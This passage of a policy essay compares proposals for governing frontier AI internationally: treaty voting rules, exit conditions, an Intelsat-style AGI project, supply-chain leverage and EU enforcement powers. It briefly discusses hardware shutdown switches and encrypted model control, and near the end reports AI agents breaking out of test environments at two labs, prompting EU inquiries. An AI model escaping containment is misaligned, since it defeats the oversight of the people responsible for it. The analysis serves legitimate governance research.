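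This could frighten the Netherlands or Japan more than the United States, because a smaller state would probably have to comply, while nobody could easily force a superpower to dismantle its data centres. The paper mentions stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but leaves them out of the draft agreement.

The agreement would also give the Council control over the best leverage that some non-developer states have. Moving chipmaking machines between members, or even within one, would need the Council's consensus. The Dutch government now decides, under heavy American pressure, whether the Dutch company ASML may export its most advanced machines. If the Netherlands joined, it would need permission from both the United States and China.

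### Who would decide to relax the limits

An agreement that stops AI development needs some way to let it start again. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls this "exit", by which he mostly means relaxing the limits for everyone, not one state leaving. He examined eight agreements and families of agreements, including the nuclear, biological weapons and ozone treaties, and found that none specified the conditions under which it would end because it had done its job.

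Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computing used in training. He recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe damage to society. The parties would then have to agree to them. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

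The organisation would therefore write the proposal, and governments would decide. Finke considered letting a council of experts decide, but he thought states would be less willing to join if experts could overrule them on how much risk to accept. If the signatories were the 32 NATO members and China, Iceland would formally have as much power to reject the conditions as the United States. He also suggested that a smaller group of signatories could decide for all of them. If that group were the United States and China, the result would be close to the two-state council.

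The rule for deadlocks could matter more than which states take part in decisions. The limits in Finke's plan expire after five years without agreement to continue them, so a state that wanted to end them might only have to refuse every proposal. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets no end date, so a state could keep the limits in place just by refusing to relax them. Non-developer states that fear AI would do better under permanent limits, even without a vote, as long as at least one of the two Council members stayed cautious.

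Finke would let a single state leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken that long, and a member might need to respond if an outsider suddenly started to catch up. Easy withdrawal should make states less afraid to join, but a developer state could be training above the cap a few months after deciding to leave.

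### An AI project modelled on Intelsat

States could develop AI together instead of stopping development. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the voting shares and interim agreement of the original Intelsat to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The author calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

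The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, including whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders.

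The United States could block a major decision alone, since the others would have only 48% of the votes. Any four of the other founders could also block one, because the remaining five would fall short of the six required. This shared veto is more authority over a release than any non-developer state has today. American allies would get it partly because the plan gives the United States so much control over everything else.

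The plan also backs the votes with technical controls. All the founders would have switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If engineers can make it work, each founder would also hold part of an encrypted model, which nobody could use unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. An American government that wanted to seize the project would then have to defeat the switches and the encryption as well as break a treaty.

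China would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would refuse. China could buy shares, but only 23% of the equity would be for sale, and China would need more than a third of the votes to block a major decision. This gives China a strong reason to continue its own programme. If it did, the plan would exclude it from AI-related trade.

Countries that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of a 10% share of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get around 1% of the equity, and Nigeria about 0.2%. Board seats would go only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. Forethought admits that the arrangement would be unjust to most of the world's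 population, but doubts that a fairer one is feasible.

Other researchers would leave AI development to companies and encourage people and governments around the world to buy shares in them. That could spread the profits more widely, but each company's home government would still make the rules.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The treaty, then the United States and China together | The treaty, then all parties, on a new organisation's proposal | The project's members, with 52% of votes for the United States |
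| Who can block a major change | The United States or China | Any party, unless a smaller group decides | The United States, or any four other founders |
| What outsiders to the inner group get | Supervised chips and a voice | Pressure to sign | Cheap access to AI and a small share of equity |
| What leaving costs | Large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Four months' wait | Trade related to AI, if the state trains frontier models |

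### Proposals for equal participation

The case for including developing countries in rule-making has support in China. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for states at every level of development to "participate equally in setting governance agendas, formulating rules, and negotiating technical standards". Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and from universities in several countries.

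The proposed platform would have a mandate from the UN General Assembly and some power to oversee its members. Conventions could gradually create binding duties. In an emergency, the system should be able to suspend dangerous research or halt the use of a model. This proposal is far more ambitious than the UN panel and Dialogue, neither of which can halt research or the use of a model.

Giving states an equal part in writing rules doesn't settle how many votes it takes to adopt one, or whether China would obey a decision it opposed. The proposal also criticises export controls and rules made by "small cliques", which are long-standing Chinese complaints about American policy. It may be sincere, but it would give China a larger audience for those complaints before it gave Kenya any power over a Chinese model.

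Some influential researchers would also give countries unequal roles at summits. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tracks. In the first, countries with leading AI capabilities, expertise or regulation would set the agenda on advanced AI and vote on who hosts the summits, and leading companies would take part. In the second, a wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public. A government in the wider group could speak about AI in its hospitals but would have little say over which dangers the summit discussed.

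Some researchers have suggested that middle powers form a coalition to deter anyone, including a superpower, from building superintelligence. The coalition could adopt rules without American or Chinese permission. To enforce them, though, its members would have to threaten the United States and China, the world's two strongest economies, and stay united when those countries threatened them back.

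### One threshold under three rules

A worked example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a threshold regime has 100 members, and one of them proposes to ban the release of any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help when its safeguards are off. Three voting rules are available:

- **Two-state veto:** the United States and China must both agree, and nobody else votes.
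- **Double majority:** the proposal needs a majority of five states that build frontier AI or supply essential parts of the chip industry (the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) and a majority of the other 95.
- **One state, one vote:** the proposal needs two-thirds of all members, or 67 votes.

Everyone votes, and those not listed as opponents are in favour.

| Who opposes the ban | Two-state veto | Double majority | One state, one vote |
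|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| United States and China | Fails | Passes, with 3 of the 5 | Passes |
| United States, China and Japan | Fails | Fails, with 2 of the 5 | Passes |
| 34 of the other 95 | Passes | Passes, with 61 of the 95 | Fails, with 66 of 100 |
| 48 of the other 95 | Passes | Fails, with 47 of the 95 | Fails, with 52 of 100 |

Under the two-state veto, only the two builders can stop the ban, and either can do so alone. Under one state, one vote, they need 32 allies to stop it. That is possible, since many governments at the UN worry that safety rules will keep AI from them. If the builders can't find enough allies, they can decline to join, and a ban that passed by 98 votes to 2 would not bind the only states with models to release.

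Under the double majority, the United States needs two of the other four states in its group to block the ban. Suppose the 95 states all support the ban, and each of the four independently has a 0.7 chance of siding with the United States. The United States then has about a 0.08 chance of defeat, below the 0.13 that the imaginary state in the participation condition would accept. If each has only a 0.5 chance, the risk rises to 0.31 and that state would stay out of the agreement. In reality the four would influence each other, and China might side with the United States only when its own companies had a similar model ready.

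The results also depend on whether members are voting to ban models or to permit their release. If a dangerous model needed the regime's permission before release, the two-state veto would let the United States and China each block every such release by the other. Under one state, one vote, 34 members could withhold permission. A developer state that would accept a veto over new bans might refuse to join a regime that gave its rival a veto over its products.

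### Whether the builders would judge themselves

A serious weakness of the two-state council is that it can inspect a suspected secret site only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, no member can veto such an inspection. Either country could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement, since no article requires an accused member to abstain.

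Scher and colleagues rely on rivalry between the United States and China to make up for this. Each would investigate the other with its own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. Routine checks at declared data centres would need no vote. Any member with credible evidence of a violation could also act without waiting for the Council. That member would normally try sanctions first, but the draft permits sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on the facilities, and other members promise not to retaliate. All members would have the same right to attack, but a small state such as Belgium could hardly use it against a Chinese data centre.

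Rivalry between the two offers some protection if one of them cheats, but none if they agree. They might both want economic growth badly enough to raise the limit, or refuse chipmaking machines to a country that could become a competitor. Other members would then bear the risk or the loss without a vote, which is the problem binding authority was supposed to solve.

A body with equal votes has the opposite problem. It could write a strict rule that regulated nobody who had the technology, as the supporters of the nuclear ban treaty did. Its defenders can reply that the members would at least agree on a rule for their own markets. The members might also establish a norm that made a dangerous release more embarrassing, although the nuclear evidence gives little reason to expect that to stop a determined government.

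An agenda right could give non-developer states more power than a right to be heard but less than a veto. It would let, say, 20 members put a proposed threshold before the Council, which would have to vote on it within a month and publish its reasons. The states that build frontier AI would keep their vetoes but could no longer stop a proposal they disliked from reaching a vote. The draft by Scher and colleagues already lets members recommend amendments, so adding this right would be a small change to its text.

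A delaying vote would be stronger. A majority of non-developer states could postpone a model's release for 90 days while they tested it and repaired the flaws it could exploit. The developer state could then release it. Britain's House of Lords has a similar power, since it can delay most laws for about a year but usually cannot stop them.

In the participation condition, the imaginary state had a benefit of 10, an outside option of 6 and a loss of 30 from a lost vote. With those numbers, it would accept only about one chance in eight of having to shelve a model altogether. If the other states can only delay a release, and the loss from a delay is only 5, it will accept a chance of defeat of up to (10 − 6) ÷ 5 = 0.8. The other states could therefore use a delaying vote often without making it leave.

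However, delays may have significant drawbacks in AI. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best freely downloadable model, which is Chinese, only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A 90-day delay that applied only to American releases could therefore use up most or all of that public lead. The delay would be easier to accept if Chinese models at the same threshold had to wait as long and developers could meanwhile give their models to people defending hospitals and power grids.

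### Leverage without votes

Non-developer states can also influence the states that build frontier AI by controlling things they need. Chips are the clearest example because so few companies can do each step of making them. Scher and colleagues note that ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI, and that two or three companies dominate the special memory those processors need. Forethought suggests that supplier countries could threaten to withhold these products from the United States, or to sell them to China, unless the United States shared control of AGI.

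The threat has limits. A company can keep using the chips it already has for several years, so a cut-off would not stop a model that was almost ready. ASML's machines contain American parts, which lets Washington interfere with Dutch exports, and the Netherlands depends on the United States for its defence. The Netherlands already withholds ASML's most advanced machines from China, so it has little left to withhold, and China is building its own chip industry. The suppliers would have the most influence before a treaty is signed, when the United States wants a secure supply and they can still ask for seats in return.

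Minerals give more countries some bargaining power, but that power is harder to use against AI developers specifically. Most cobalt goes into batteries and metal alloys, so if the Democratic Republic of the Congo withheld it, carmakers would suffer well before AI developers did. Much of the world's mineral refining also takes place in China, so a mining country may need Chinese cooperation to put pressure on anyone.

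A country that hosts data centres can cut off their electricity, inspect them or, in an extreme case, seize the chips. But by the UN panel's figures, all countries other than the United States and China together account for only about 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Companies can also choose a friendlier host for their next data centre. A host would gain more leverage if the agreement moved important computers abroad. Scher and colleagues mention this as a way to discourage withdrawal, since the host could confiscate or destroy the equipment of a state that left.

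### The European Union's powers over AI providers

Control of a large market is probably the most usable leverage, and the European Union has written it into law. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The Commission can impose these fines without a vote in the United States.

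Few other governments have anything similar. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that regulate AI but have no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of their testing bodies had the power to act on a bad result. These governments could give themselves stronger powers without waiting for a treaty.

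The Commission's first major case may concern the AI agents that broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. By mid-October it had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU's powers would not extend to dangers inside a laboratory, and neither would a treaty that covered only model releases.

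Researchers disagree about whether European rules change how companies build models for everyone else. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and simply give European customers more paperwork. Another argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much, so the code would also protect people outside Europe. The answer probably depends on the rule, because a company can write a risk assessment for Europe alone, but safety measures used in training a model affect everyone who uses it.

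The Commission also has to consider what Europe would lose if it blocked a leading model. European companies would have to use a weaker one while their competitors abroad did not, and hospitals might lose a tool for finding security flaws. The United States could respond with tariffs, as it threatened to do over shipping. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile for reasons like these. A large fine may therefore be easier to impose than a ban, though a rich company might simply pay it.

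European powers could still make a threshold regime more attractive to the United States. American developers now have to satisfy the European Commission whether or not their government joins such a regime. If the EU agreed to accept the regime's tests in place of its own, joining would spare American companies a separate European test.

Countries outside the EU have no say in how the Commission uses its powers. Kenya may be as exposed as France to an attack using an American model, but its government cannot vote on whether the Commission opens an investigation, accepts a company's promises or trades away a fine in a tariff dispute.
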